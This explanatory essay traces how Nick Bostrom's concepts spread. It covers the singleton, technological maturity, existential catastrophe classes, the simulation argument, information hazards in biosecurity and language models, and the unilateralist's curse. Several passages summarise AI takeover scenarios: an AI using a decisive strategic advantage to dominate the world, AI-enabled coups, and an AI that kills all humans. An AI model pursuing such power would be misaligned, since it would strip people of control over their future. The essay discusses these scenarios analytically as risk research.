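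Wendt's theory met objections that also apply, less strongly, to Bostrom's hypothesis. In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005), Shannon argued that Wendt both neglects and relies on human agency, and that calling the outcome inevitable distracts from the conditions that could bring it about. Wendt was a founder of constructivism, which stresses how states' ideas and choices shape world politics. E-International Relations' *The Paradox of Path Dependence* objects to any theory in which history moves towards a fixed end, because early events can close off some futures and open others. Bostrom claims only that a singleton is likely, so he can accept that the order of events matters, but he still needs to explain why so many different paths should lead to a singleton.

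According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, practically no one in the debates among international relations theorists and liberal philosophers endorses a centralised and coercive world government, and Wendt is something of an outlier. Yet *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in *Ethics & International Affairs*, reported that the idea was returning to mainstream scholarship, and that universities were routinely advertising posts in "global governance", a term few people would have known a decade earlier. So there was an audience for a new concept in the years just after Bostrom's note came out. But he had published it in a philosophy journal, and its five references include no study in international relations theory. The note doesn't mention Wendt, whose article had appeared three years before.

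The political scientist Daniel Deudney has worked on both themes in Bostrom's definition, world order and space. Wendt credits him with showing that modern weapons have made war more destructive and increased the scale on which people can organise a state. In his 2020 book *Dark Skies*, Deudney argued that settling space would make catastrophic conflict more likely and could help an oppressive world government to form. He favoured holding back from large-scale settlement. In his note, Bostrom instead points to a singleton strong enough to keep settlement orderly, and he treats an independent colony as the end of a singleton. Deudney needs no special term for this, because he can discuss the colonies, their weapons and the governments at home separately.

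### Who says "singleton"

*Superintelligence* gave the term its largest audience in 2014. Bostrom links it to a "decisive strategic advantage", which EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines as superiority sufficient for complete world domination. Whoever holds such an advantage could use it to form a singleton, but might not. In *Superintelligent takeover*, an article in the management magazine *Dialogue*, Walker writes that "quintessentially human considerations" kept the United States from using its nuclear monopoly to create a singleton in the 1940s, and that an AI might face few such barriers. The article brings the term to business readers, but Walker says it draws heavily on Bostrom's chapter, so it is closer to a summary than to independent use.

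Writers on AI risk do use the term in their own arguments. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives Bostrom's definition in a footnote and pairs it with decisive strategic advantage. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) narrows the concept to a "singleton AI" and argues against it, claiming that rigid top-down control breeds resistance and that nature tends towards networks of cooperating parts. But Bostrom's singleton needn't be rigid, and the paper's biological examples don't count against it, because an animal with the decentralised internal control the paper describes still acts as one agent.

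Even people close to the field have moved to ordinary words. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, warns of a state gaining a "strategic monopoly". It attributes the fear of a "one-world government" to opponents of export controls on AI chips. The strategy it recommends is "multipolar", a standard term in international relations, and combines deterrence, limits on the spread of dangerous AI, and containment. A defence official would already know these terms. Forethought's 2025 report on how a small group could seize power is called *AI-Enabled Coups*, and the LessWrong post *Here Are The Pathways* also refers to such coups and to "stable authoritarianism or totalitarianism". These phrases name what has gone wrong, whereas "singleton" also covers a benign world republic.

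Writers on lock-in are divided over the term singleton. *What is lock in* reports that in 2021 the physicist Jess Riedel used Bostrom's term to define lock-in: if a singleton run by artificial general intelligence has values that don't change over time, those values are locked in. The definition is precise about both the source of power and what makes the outcome permanent. But it is too narrow, because lock-in could also happen among many rulers, as it would if MacAskill and Assadi are right that the first division of space would last. Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century lock in* avoids this problem by defining lock-in by its effects, as a state in which who holds power, or which ideologies dominate, stays fixed indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. In their case against maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi call the authority a world government instead.

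Political scientists and lawyers seem to have made little use of the term. No known treaty or statute uses it in Bostrom's sense, and outside writing about AI it appears mostly in explanations for general readers, such as Silber's column.

The word also had other meanings before Bostrom used it. His note mentions the mathematical one, a set with one member. In software, a singleton is a component that a program may create only once, such as a log that every other part of the program writes to. In obstetrics, it is a baby who isn't a twin or other multiple, and since most babies are singletons, the word is common in medical journals. Anyone searching for Bostrom's meaning therefore has to add "world order" or "superintelligence", and the results come mainly from people who already share his vocabulary.

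## Technological maturity

Technological maturity is at the opposite end of the scale from the wise-singleton threshold, which is a minimum level of ability. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom defined it as having capabilities that would bring both economic output and mastery of the natural world "close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved". He didn't tie it to particular inventions, so it includes a cure for ageing only if physics and the available resources allow one.

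Bostrom counts only *premature* extinction as an existential catastrophe. Because the stars will eventually burn out, he needed a benchmark to separate an early end from an unavoidable one. He chose technological maturity, then used it to classify everything else that could go permanently wrong.

### Four kinds of existential catastrophe

In Bostrom's scheme, human extinction means that humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity. If an engineered virus killed everyone in 2090, humanity would have died out before developing most of its possible capabilities.

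Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Bostrom calls one form of this unrecovered collapse. For example, a nuclear war could destroy industry, and the survivors, with no coal or ore left near the surface, could farm by hand until the Earth became uninhabitable. Humanity could instead recover and collapse repeatedly. It could also level off peacefully before reaching maturity, which Bostrom calls plateauing.

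In a flawed realisation, humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a way that is irreparably bad. Bostrom's example is a world in which machines replace biological minds but aren't conscious. Their civilisation might be immensely rich and capable, but nobody in it could enjoy anything.

Subsequent ruination occurs when a civilisation reaches technological maturity with good prospects and later loses them permanently. For example, it might live well across a thousand star systems for a million years, then fight a war whose winners keep everyone else in misery for ever.

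These classes roughly match the bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers of 2002, with maturity replacing posthumanity. "Humanity" here means intelligent life that began on Earth, so if an AI killed every human and then built a mature civilisation of its own, the result would be a flawed realisation rather than extinction. If that civilisation were good enough, the result might not be an existential catastrophe at all. By contrast, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes literal extinction, the collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment. All three describe what happens to people, so the AI's later achievements wouldn't change the classification.

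### The simulation argument

The idea of technological maturity reached its largest audience through Bostrom's simulation argument. In a 2003 article in the *Philosophical Quarterly*, he argued that at least one of three propositions is true: almost all civilisations like ours die out before reaching a "posthuman" stage, almost no posthuman civilisations run many detailed simulations of their ancestors, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. By "posthuman" he meant roughly what he later called technologically mature, and in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025) he describes what a "technologically mature civilization" could do.

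Let f be the fraction of civilisations that reach maturity, and N the average number of ancestor simulations that a mature civilisation runs. If each simulation contains as many people as a real history does before maturity, there are fN simulated histories for every real one. The simulated share of all people with experiences like ours is then

fN/(fN + 1)

Suppose a fraction f of civilisations, one in a thousand, reaches maturity, and one in a thousand of those runs a billion simulations. The average number of simulations per mature civilisation, N, is then a million, fN is a thousand, and 99.9 per cent of people like us are simulated. The simulated share can be small only if f or N is extremely small, which gives the first two propositions.

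A mature civilisation could run a billion simulations of human mental history with little of its computing power. Bostrom estimated that simulating every thought anyone has ever had would take at most about 10³⁶ operations. The planet-sized computer in his astronomical-waste calculation, at 10⁴² operations a second, could do that a billion times in about 17 minutes. The simulation argument therefore needs only a lower bound on the maximum feasible capability, and even a much lower one than Bostrom's would be enough.

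Critics of the simulation argument mostly object that a simulation would need too many resources. The astrophysicist Franco Vazza argued in 2025 that physical limits make it nearly impossible that our universe is a simulation. Bostrom answers that a simulation has to look real only to the people inside it, so it can leave out most of the universe until somebody looks. Another objection is that if we are in a simulation, what we know about computers might not apply to the world outside it. Bostrom replies that if we are in a simulation, the argument's third proposition is already true, and if we are not, our evidence is sound.

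Physicists have proposed tests of the simulation hypothesis, such as looking in high-energy cosmic rays for traces of a grid on which a computer might calculate space. Philosophers of religion have used the hypothesis to explain why a good God would allow natural disasters, which could be the simulators' fault. In 2019 Bostrom spent much of a long conversation on Joe Rogan's podcast discussing the objection that we might live before anyone has built a simulation. He thinks this is possible but improbable, because if everyone with experiences like ours believed it, nearly all of them would be wrong. But these audiences took up the idea that they might be living in a computer rather than the concept of technological maturity, which a physicist doesn't need in order to search for a grid in cosmic rays.

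### *Deep Utopia*

Technological maturity serves a different purpose in Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024), which supposes that superintelligence goes well. Human labour becomes obsolete, and people enter "post-instrumentality", a condition in which no practical purpose requires their efforts. At technological maturity, human nature becomes malleable too. Someone who now practises the piano for years could have the skill, or simply the pleasure of playing, put directly into her brain. *New Book Summary*, a newsletter digest, reports that Bostrom calls this power over oneself "autopotency", and notes that limits on what is possible would remain. Bostrom asks what would give life meaning under those conditions. He stipulates maturity to set practical problems aside, so his question doesn't depend on whether anyone could measure maturity or will ever reach it.

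Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* introduced the term to some readers who weren't thinking about existential risk. Matthew Hammerton reviewed the book for philosophers in *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024). Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* criticizes Bostrom for never considering how anything other than humans would fare "under conditions of technological maturity", and says that a solved universe ruled by people with their present biology is a fantasy. In the journal *Humanology*, Agatonović (2025) argues that from the standpoint of technological maturity a deep utopia is a realistic goal, and that it would be unrealistic to assume people will still need to work. Both pieces use the term in their own arguments, but both are discussing Bostrom's book.

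### A maximum that nobody can see

Technological maturity is harder to use as a benchmark for real civilisations than in a thought experiment, because nobody knows what the maximum is. Physics rules out some technologies, such as faster-than-light travel, but doesn't provide a full list of what is possible. A slowdown in progress is also a poor sign that the maximum has been reached. By the mid-1940s designers had got about as much as they could from the piston aircraft engine, but that wasn't the limit of flight, because jets were already flying.

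*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Progress Forum, describes maturity as the point where exponential growth levels off at the top of an S-curve. But growth would also level off in a civilisation that had stagnated. If a civilisation's scientists had discovered nothing important for ten thousand years, they might have no way of telling whether they had reached maturity or were stuck on a plateau, which Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe.

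Bostrom could fairly answer that he meant his classification to define bad outcomes, not to diagnose them. It is also hardest to tell whether a civilization has reached technological maturity when it is close to it. Humanity plainly hasn't reached it today, since we have no cure for Alzheimer's disease and no known physical law rules one out. A donor choosing between projects doesn't need to know more than that.

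The essay also identifies an unproven assumption, that maturity is stable and only the route to it is dangerous. On this view, humanity would be safe if it discovered every possible technology at once, because it would have the defences as well as the weapons. But if some mature technology let any individual destroy civilisation and no defence against it were possible, reaching maturity would make subsequent ruination likely.

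Engineers and astronomers have scales that they can apply in practice. NASA's technology readiness levels, first developed in the 1970s, rate the maturity of a single technology from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where the finished system has worked on a real mission. The US Department of Defense and the European Union's research programmes later adopted versions of them. The *Report of the Snowmass 2021 Collider Implementation Task Force* (2022) used readiness levels to compare proposals for new particle colliders. The task force asked the backers of each proposal to name the three to five critical technologies with the highest technical risk and to score each one in five risk categories. Less developed proposals had more risky parts, so the task force extended every list to five to make the comparison fairer. The scores involve judgement, but sceptics can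 check them against prototypes.

The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by energy use in 1964. A Type I civilisation uses about as much power as is available on its planet, a Type II uses the output of its star, and a Type III uses the output of its galaxy. Carl Sagan turned the types into a continuous scale, K = (log₁₀P − 6)/10, where P is power in watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which puts it at 0.73. Astronomers can look for the higher types because a civilisation that used most of a galaxy's starlight would give off that energy as infrared heat. A search of about 100,000 galaxies, published in 2015, found no obvious case.

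| Measure | What it ranks | What an observer checks | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology readiness levels | One technology | Tests, prototypes, missions | The system works in real use |
| Kardashev scale | A civilisation | Power used, in watts | The output of a galaxy |
| Technological maturity | A civilisation | No agreed test | Nearly everything that is feasible |

The Kardashev scale measures how much energy a civilisation uses, while Bostrom's benchmark of technological maturity measures what it is able to do. A mature society that chose to live modestly on one planet would therefore rank lower on the Kardashev scale than a wasteful one with less advanced technology.

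### Goal or precondition?

A harder objection is that the definition treats advanced technology as part of humanity's purpose. Carla Zoe Cremer, at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Luke Kemp, at the Cambridge centre, made this case from inside the field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They called the field's dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and traced it to transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. In this view, a future with maximal technology could contain enormous value, and failing to realise that value would be an existential catastrophe. They added that this makes avoiding such a catastrophe an overwhelming duty that could justify exceptional measures.

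Cremer and Kemp ask readers to compare a nuclear war that kills everyone with a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's definition counts both as existential catastrophes, and they doubt that many people would see the two as morally equivalent. Bostrom doesn't say that they are equally bad, so the wording is a little unfair. But under maxipok, a donor would have no reason to prefer the peaceful billion years to the war.

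Defenders reply that the ability to choose is what matters. Avital Balwit, in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, points out that Bostrom objected to the "permanent foreclosure" of any transformation of human nature, which is different from wanting to force people to transform. She writes that some longtermists would be happy if humans kept their bodies and spent the next billion years on a more peaceful and equal Earth. On this reading, the sustainable society is a catastrophe only if its members could never change their minds. Bostrom's 2013 paper partly supports this reading. He argued that our present ideas about value may be confused, so we should try to leave our descendants with great powers and the wisdom to use them well.

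But Bostrom's four classes of existential risk are stricter than the option-keeping defence. A society that freely declined the technology in every generation would never reach maturity, and so would count as permanently stagnant. Having the capability isn't always enough to avoid existential catastrophe, because one form of flawed realisation is a mature civilisation that fails to put its technology to good use. Developing every capability can also close options, since people can't easily return to a world in which nobody knows how to make a particular weapon. The option-keeping defence therefore works better as an amendment to Bostrom's definition than as an explanation of it.

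Some people in the community have accepted much of the objection. *Existential risk is badly named and leads to narrow focus*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that maturity is desirable mainly as a means of maximising the number of happy minds, which most moral theories don't require. On this view, grouping stagnation with extinction weakens the case for preventing extinction, which people of nearly any moral outlook can support. The post proposes four separate headings: extinction and collapse, which are widely shared concerns, and plateaus and flawed realisations, which are contested.

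### From maturity to potential

Toby Ord removed technological maturity from the definition of existential catastrophe. *The Precipice* (2020), the field's best-known book for general readers, defines such a catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's "longterm potential". Ord recommends that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection", an extended collective discussion of what to do with that potential. In *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, Haydn Belfield grants that many criticisms of Bostrom "strike true" but thinks Ord escapes them. If humanity decided after the Long Reflection never to leave Earth or become posthuman, longtermists needn't regard its potential as lost.

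Cremer and Kemp think Ord's definition keeps Bostrom's commitment but hides it. Ord's last chapter dwells on transhumanism and the settlement of space, and he still counts an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as existential. Cremer and Kemp also find his order of events circular, because people need some idea of humanity's potential before they can list the threats to it, but the Long Reflection is supposed to come afterwards. Bostrom's definition was at least open about its values. "Potential" is also no easier to observe than maturity. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, published in 2015 by a think tank for emerging technologies, had already objected that no facts could settle a dispute about what the word means.

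Later writers nevertheless borrowed Ord's wording. *The Precipice* uses "maturity" for something humanity lacks in handling its technology, alongside coordination and foresight. An interviewer for the Los Angeles Review of Books likewise asked Ord about the gap between technological power and "civilizational maturity". In this sense, a civilisation could have every possible technology and still be immature.

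*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adopts Ord's definition and explains that it covers extinction, technological or social stagnation, unrecoverable collapse and dystopia. This list includes most of Bostrom's classes but not technological maturity, the benchmark that defined them. Sundaram and Mani's narrower 2025 definition also leaves out the peaceful plateau, which counted as a catastrophe only because of the idea of maturity.

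## Information hazards

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or help someone to cause it. The concept is easier to recognise than technological maturity because it includes minor everyday cases, such as a film review that gives away the ending. The paper aims to catalogue and name the ways in which true information can hurt people. It sets aside false information because many of its dangers are obvious, and leaves open how common or serious the harms are and what governments should do about them.

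### Bostrom's typology

Bostrom sorts information hazards by the harm they do and by how the information travels. He distinguishes six ways it can travel, which he calls modes of transfer. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the combination of a safe. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, which can be enough to set a competent person to work without the details. For instance, a firm that sees a rival's new product learns that such a product is possible long before it learns how to make one. An attention hazard comes from drawing notice to information that is already public, as when a newspaper article fills a quiet beach with visitors even though the beach has been on maps for decades.

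The remaining modes depend less on a message's content. A template hazard arises because people copy one another, often without noticing, so a writer who reads too much bad prose may begin to write it. In a signalling hazard, what people say or do reveals something about them. Serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts cranks, because colleagues might take them for cranks too, and the subject then goes unstudied. An evocation hazard depends on how someone tells a story. A vivid account of a plane crash can frighten a nervous passenger who would have read the accident statistics calmly.

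The harms also fall into six groups, and most of them have mild examples:

| Kind of risk | Mild example | How true information does the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | A job applicant loses to a rival who knew more | It strengthens a competitor |
| To social organisation and markets | Owners of good used cars can't get a fair price | Sellers know something that buyers don't |
| Of irrationality and error | People who see a high number on a wheel of fortune guess that Africa has more countries | An irrelevant fact pulls their estimate towards it |
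| To valuable states and activities | A football fan hears the score before watching the recorded match | Knowing the result removes the suspense |
| From information technology | An email program makes it too easy to send a reply to everyone in the contact list | The system delivers information to the wrong people |
| From development | Better medicine and farming cut infant mortality and lead to overpopulation | New knowledge gives people abilities with bad side effects |

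The used-car example comes from the economist George Akerlof. Suppose half the used cars on sale are worth £8,000 and half £2,000, and only the sellers know which are which. A buyer who can't tell them apart will offer about £5,000. Owners of the better cars won't sell at that price, so buyers learn to expect a bad car and offer £2,000. The market in good used cars disappears, although nobody lied or meant any harm. This happens because only the sellers know which cars are good, and giving buyers that information would fix it.

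Information can also mislead people who reason well. Bostrom imagines hundreds of drivers on their way to a music festival who reach a junction with vandalised signs. Each has a hazy memory that gives her a two-thirds chance of turning the right way. In thick fog, they all rely on memory and about two-thirds arrive. In clear weather, each driver can see the cars ahead. The first two have a 1/3 × 1/3, or one-in-nine, chance of both turning the wrong way. If they do, the third driver will reasonably trust their agreement over her own memory, as will everyone behind her, and nobody will reach the festival.

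The concept of an information hazard doesn't require a view about the far future. Doctors running a drug trial hide from patients who is getting the placebo, courts keep some facts from juries, firms guard trade secrets, and a hospital manager may worry that a leak of medical records would hurt her patients. Bostrom also wrote that advances in biotechnology or AI could create existential risks, and that even studying existential risk might do more harm than good, because researchers who have a good idea will want to share it. But people can use the concept without accepting any of that, which they can't easily do with maxipok or astronomical waste.

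### The term biologists already had

Biologists had a name for the most serious cases before Bostrom's paper appeared. In *Securing a Risky Future*, a dissertation at the University of Hamburg, Opper (2026) traces "dual-use research of concern" to the months after the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed. The US National Research Council set up an 18-member committee to consider how terrorists might misuse biology. Its 2003 report, known as the Fink Report after the committee's chairman, defined "experiments of concern" and recommended a permanent advisory board, which became the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. The phrase "dual-use research of concern" came out of the discussion that followed, and usually means civilian research that seems to need extra security.

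The US government's definition covers life-science research that someone could foreseeably misapply, with little or no modification, to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security.

Two disputes over publishing research tested the idea. In 2005 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a mathematical model of a terrorist attack on the American milk supply. Its editors had consulted government officials and printed an editorial explaining why other scientists should be able to build on the work. Late in 2011, laboratories in the Netherlands and Wisconsin submitted papers about bird flu viruses they had altered to spread between mammals. The advisory board wanted the journals to leave out some details, the World Health Organization argued for full publication, and the board then changed its mind. The first US policy on overseeing such research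 followed in March 2012.

Bostrom's term reached a field that already had an advisory board and its own phrase, "dual-use research of concern", and that soon adopted a policy. The phrase has also spread internationally. Opper compares American and German policy documents and finds a shared international discussion of dual-use research of concern that has influenced Germany's response.

The official category, dual-use research of concern, is practical to apply. Under the 2014 US policy, an experiment came under review if it used one of the listed pathogens or toxins and belonged to one of seven types. A university could check both conditions without predicting how someone might misuse the results. But the test could miss dangerous findings about unlisted organisms and dangerous ideas that did not come from experiments.

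### Who would use the information?

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) brought Bostrom's definition into this debate. It appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis*, online in November 2018 and in print the following year. Four of its five authors worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, including Anders Sandberg, who also co-wrote the paper on the unilateralist's curse. The fifth, Gigi Gronvall, was a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University. People from the originating community therefore brought the term into biosecurity themselves, though in a mainstream journal and with a colleague from the field.

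Lewis and colleagues start from the premise that security rules in biology concentrate on physical materials, while information is increasingly the greater worry. People who discuss dangerous findings usually place them on a single scale, with the benefits of openness at one end and the safety of secrecy at the other. Lewis and colleagues reject this scale because the danger of a finding depends partly on who might misuse it.

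Whether to publish a dangerous idea that is fairly easy to work out depends on who might misuse it. If the only plausible misusers are a few expert government programmes, they probably know it already, so publishing it does little harm and helps the people designing defences. If there are many unskilled misusers, publication could get them past an obstacle they would never have overcome on their own. The risk also depends on what else is known. When a project needs several pieces of knowledge, the piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous to release.

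Openness and secrecy can both backfire. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocol, Japan concluded that they thought such weapons useful and began its own programme. Trying to suppress a finding late can be worse than publishing it quietly, because the dispute reveals which finding experts fear. Bostrom would call both cases attention hazards, though Lewis and colleagues quote only his general definition and don't name his six modes.

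One dispute over publication concerned the mousepox study that had worried Bostrom in 2002. The Australian government judged it safer to publish, partly because another team might otherwise have repeated the accident without expecting it. Critics thought the paper gave potential attackers an idea, while some experts said it was useful because it prompted work on new drugs. The bird flu dispute of 2011 is harder, because publishing might help a terrorist, but withholding the results would hinder the people who watch for dangerous natural strains.

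The third dispute is the best evidence against the idea that secrecy is the cautious choice. In 2013, researchers reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins couldn't neutralise. With the journal's agreement, they withheld its genetic sequence because there was no treatment, which also limited how many laboratories could look for one. Other laboratories eventually received samples and found that the toxin was less novel than reported and that existing antitoxins worked against it. Sharing the data earlier would probably have ended the alarm sooner.

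Lewis and colleagues recommend considering hazards before the experiment starts, estimating how much a finding would help good and bad actors, and releasing it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. This could mean checking who gets access, or simply not advertising a possible misuse. The advice is better than a choice between openness and secrecy, but it requires guessing the number and skill of people nobody has identified. Lewis and colleagues also say that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, but in the botulinum case it was a reason to let more people look. They partly allow for this by adding that information which clarifies a hazard is very valuable.

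### From an idea to a procedure

Seven years later, *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) proposed a procedure for deciding whether to disclose hazardous findings. It was a working paper for the Meselson Center, which works on biological threats at RAND, an American policy research organisation. The paper found that many institutions had no systematic way to make these decisions, and that the existing literature described the problem without telling researchers what to do. Government review was slow and opaque, and it covered only federally funded work. The advisory board itself had admitted that the policies caught only a small fraction of the relevant research.

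Their procedure has these steps:

1. Before submitting a proposal, the lead researcher fills in a form of ten questions about what hazardous information the project might produce, who could misuse it and what good it could do. This takes less than half an hour, and a researcher who expects no hazard can stop after the first question.
2. If the project goes ahead, the team answers 16 more detailed questions within eight weeks of starting and no later than the midpoint.
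3. The team scores the likelihood and the consequences of misuse from 1 to 5. A five-by-five grid turns the two scores into a low, intermediate, high or critical risk.
4. Managers weigh this result against the benefits, with an independent review group if they want one. They can let the team publish normally, publish without sensitive methods or data, or share results only with people who need them. They can also stop the research.
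5. The team repeats both forms at the end, in case the work has produced a hazard that nobody expected.

For example, a project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences is an intermediate risk, so the team would publish its results without the method.

The grid works least well for the most severe outcomes, because it puts a 0.01 per cent chance of a catastrophe in the same band as a 1 per cent chance, although the expected harm differs by a factor of a hundred. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend calculating expected values directly for unlikely but grave events. The procedure also depends on researchers reporting honestly on their own projects, and it binds only the institution that adopts it. If three other laboratories have the same finding, any of them can still publish, so the unilateralist's curse still applies.

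The RAND paper copies Bostrom's definition almost word for word. Because most information could conceivably help somebody do harm, the paper also defines a narrower category for practical use, the "information hazard of concern", which it equates with the government's definition of dual-use research of concern. The older dual-use term therefore still determines which cases are serious enough to matter.

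A scientific journal has also acted on the concept. In 2025, *Science* published a study by Microsoft researchers of a weakness in biosecurity safeguards. Scientists normally publish enough detail for others to check their work, but here the full data and software could have shown people how to get round the fixes to those safeguards. According to Live Science's *AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses*, the Microsoft scientist Eric Horvitz noticed "an obvious tension in the air" among the peer reviewers. The solution was tiered access, in which anyone who wants the sensitive material applies to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a separate organisation that assesses the request. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says that, to the company's knowledge, this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access "to manage an information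 hazard".

In biosecurity, the term has reached every grade of uptake, but barely the highest. RAND has tried its forms on some of its own projects, and *Science* has made a single arrangement, for one paper. Official rules still use the older vocabulary. Atanda and colleagues list seven US government policies, plans and orders on such research between 2012 and 2025, and none has "information hazard" in its title. No known statute or regulation uses it as a defined term.

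### Leaked data in AI

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor et al., 2021), written mostly by researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sorted 21 risks into six areas and called one of them "Information Hazards". It quoted Bostrom's definition, but the risks it listed in that area are mainly about privacy and confidentiality. A language model might repeat private information from its training text or reveal sensitive material such as a trade secret or a military plan. It might also correctly infer something private about a person, such as their religion, from patterns in other people's data.

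They classed leaks of private data as a problem that people had already observed, and the other two risks as predictions. Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot, had given out names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data, which led to a class-action lawsuit against its developer. Other researchers had estimated that at least 0.1 per cent of the text produced by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was copied word for word from its training data.

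Weidinger and colleagues also excluded risks from superintelligence and from abilities they thought were several years away, citing Bostrom's 2014 book as an example of work on superintelligence. They could use his concept of information hazards without his ideas about the future of humanity because his definition doesn't connect the two.

This adaptation made the concept much narrower. A model that helped someone write malicious software would come under "malicious uses", another of the six areas, and one that gave bad medical advice under "misinformation harms". So a biosecurity researcher who worries about information hazards and an AI researcher who tests for them may be working on different problems. The classification still required that the information be true.

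*Do-Not-Answer* (2023), a later set of questions that a well-behaved language model should refuse, keeps "Information Hazards" as a risk area, with 136 questions about sensitive information on organisations and governments and 112 about private information on individuals. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) also keeps the label, with a definition close to DeepMind's. Although the term came from the study of existential risk, the paper lists it among the risks studied in AI ethics. Its separate list for AI safety includes systems that pursue goals their designers didn't intend.

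Other classifications have dropped Bostrom's term "information hazards". *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database compiled at MIT from dozens of earlier classifications, started from DeepMind's six areas but replaced the term with "Privacy & security". It kept DeepMind's description in a subcategory for leaking or correctly inferring sensitive information. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which built its classification from Reddit comments, calls the same harms exposure of personal data and leakage of commercially sensitive data and code. These names are plainer than Bostrom's term and cover a narrower set of harms.

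Some research between the two fields uses the concept more as Bostrom intended, to help decide what to publish. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that language models can help people with little training in biology match or outperform experts on some tasks. Its impact statement calls this finding a possible "attention hazard", citing Bostrom, since the news might interest the wrong people. The statement defends publication by arguing that hiding the result would leave policymakers unprepared, and says the paper leaves out any detail that could help with misuse.

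### Two popular misunderstandings

The term has also appeared with the opposite of its original meaning. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, argue that AI safety research neglects addiction and the loss of human skills. To show this, they divide the existing research into broad areas and use "information hazards" as a symbolic name for work on factual accuracy, misinformation and disinformation. Their argument doesn't depend on the name, but they report that information hazards are among the most popular topics at leading AI conferences. A reader who knew Bostrom's definition would take this to mean that researchers are worried about dangerous truths, when they are mostly worried about chatbots getting things wrong.

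Online, people often use the term for an idea that harms whoever learns it. The most notorious example is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment posted on LessWrong in 2010, in which a future AI punishes people who knew that it might exist and didn't help build it. The site's founder deleted the post and banned discussion of it, which made it famous. Most people who have considered the argument think it fails. If they are right, it falls outside Bostrom's definition, which covers only true information. The ban illustrates his warning that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire.

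*What are information hazards?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post written for the research group Convergence Analysis, tries to correct the popular belief that the term means information that harms whoever learns it. Film spoilers and bad news do harm the people who receive them, but the post argues that the most worrying hazards threaten other people. It suggests calling the kind that harms the knower "knowledge hazards" or "direct information hazards". It also recommends saying "potential information hazard" when nobody can yet describe a specific way the information would do harm, and advises against applying the label to the whole of biology. A reader commented that the concept would be vacuous if it covered all basic research.

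Even people in the originating community needed these corrections, which shows how little control they had over the term. "Information" and "hazard" are ordinary words, so people who have never read Bostrom assume they know what the phrase means. This vagueness helped the term spread, as it did for "existential risk".

### An excuse for secrecy

The main criticism of the concept is that it gives people a respectable reason to hide things. It is hard to challenge someone who says a document is too dangerous to publish, because checking the claim means reading the document. Bostrom himself notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that officials with access to secrets see danger in publication partly because their power comes from secrets.

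Scientists can have similar motives. In a commentary on the botulinum affair, Paul Keim wrote that it is "unethical to impede research competitors for personal, professional, or commercial motives". Weidinger and colleagues had a related worry that a remedy for information hazards in language models might bring new forms of censorship or put useful knowledge out of reach.

Defenders can reply that the definition names a risk and doesn't recommend any response. Bostrom says the best response is often to do nothing, because the benefits of the information far outweigh the harm. Sometimes the best response is to publish more, as when used-car buyers know less than sellers. He also suggests that the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to free speech might be an information hazard, because the social norms that protect honesty and openness might weaken if people saw convenient exceptions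 to them.

This is a fair defence of the definition, but words also influence what people do. "Hazard" suggests something to contain and does not mention benefits, whereas "dual use" at least implies two sides. The better safeguard is to ask, as Lewis and colleagues do, who would gain from a disclosure, because anyone who wants to withhold a finding then has to describe both the misuser and the people secrecy would harm. Even a good answer deserves less trust when it comes from the person who wants the secret kept. RAND's procedure only partly deals with this, because people inside the centre that did the research still make all the decisions. Under the arrangement at *Science*, Microsoft pays for the service, but a separate organisation decides who may see the data.

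## The unilateralist's curse

The unilateralist's curse arises when several people can each do something on their own, and each does it whenever she thinks it would be for the best. The thing will then happen more often than it should. RAND's procedure leaves one case of this problem unsolved, since any one laboratory can publish what the others withhold. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg set out the standard model of the effect in 2016.

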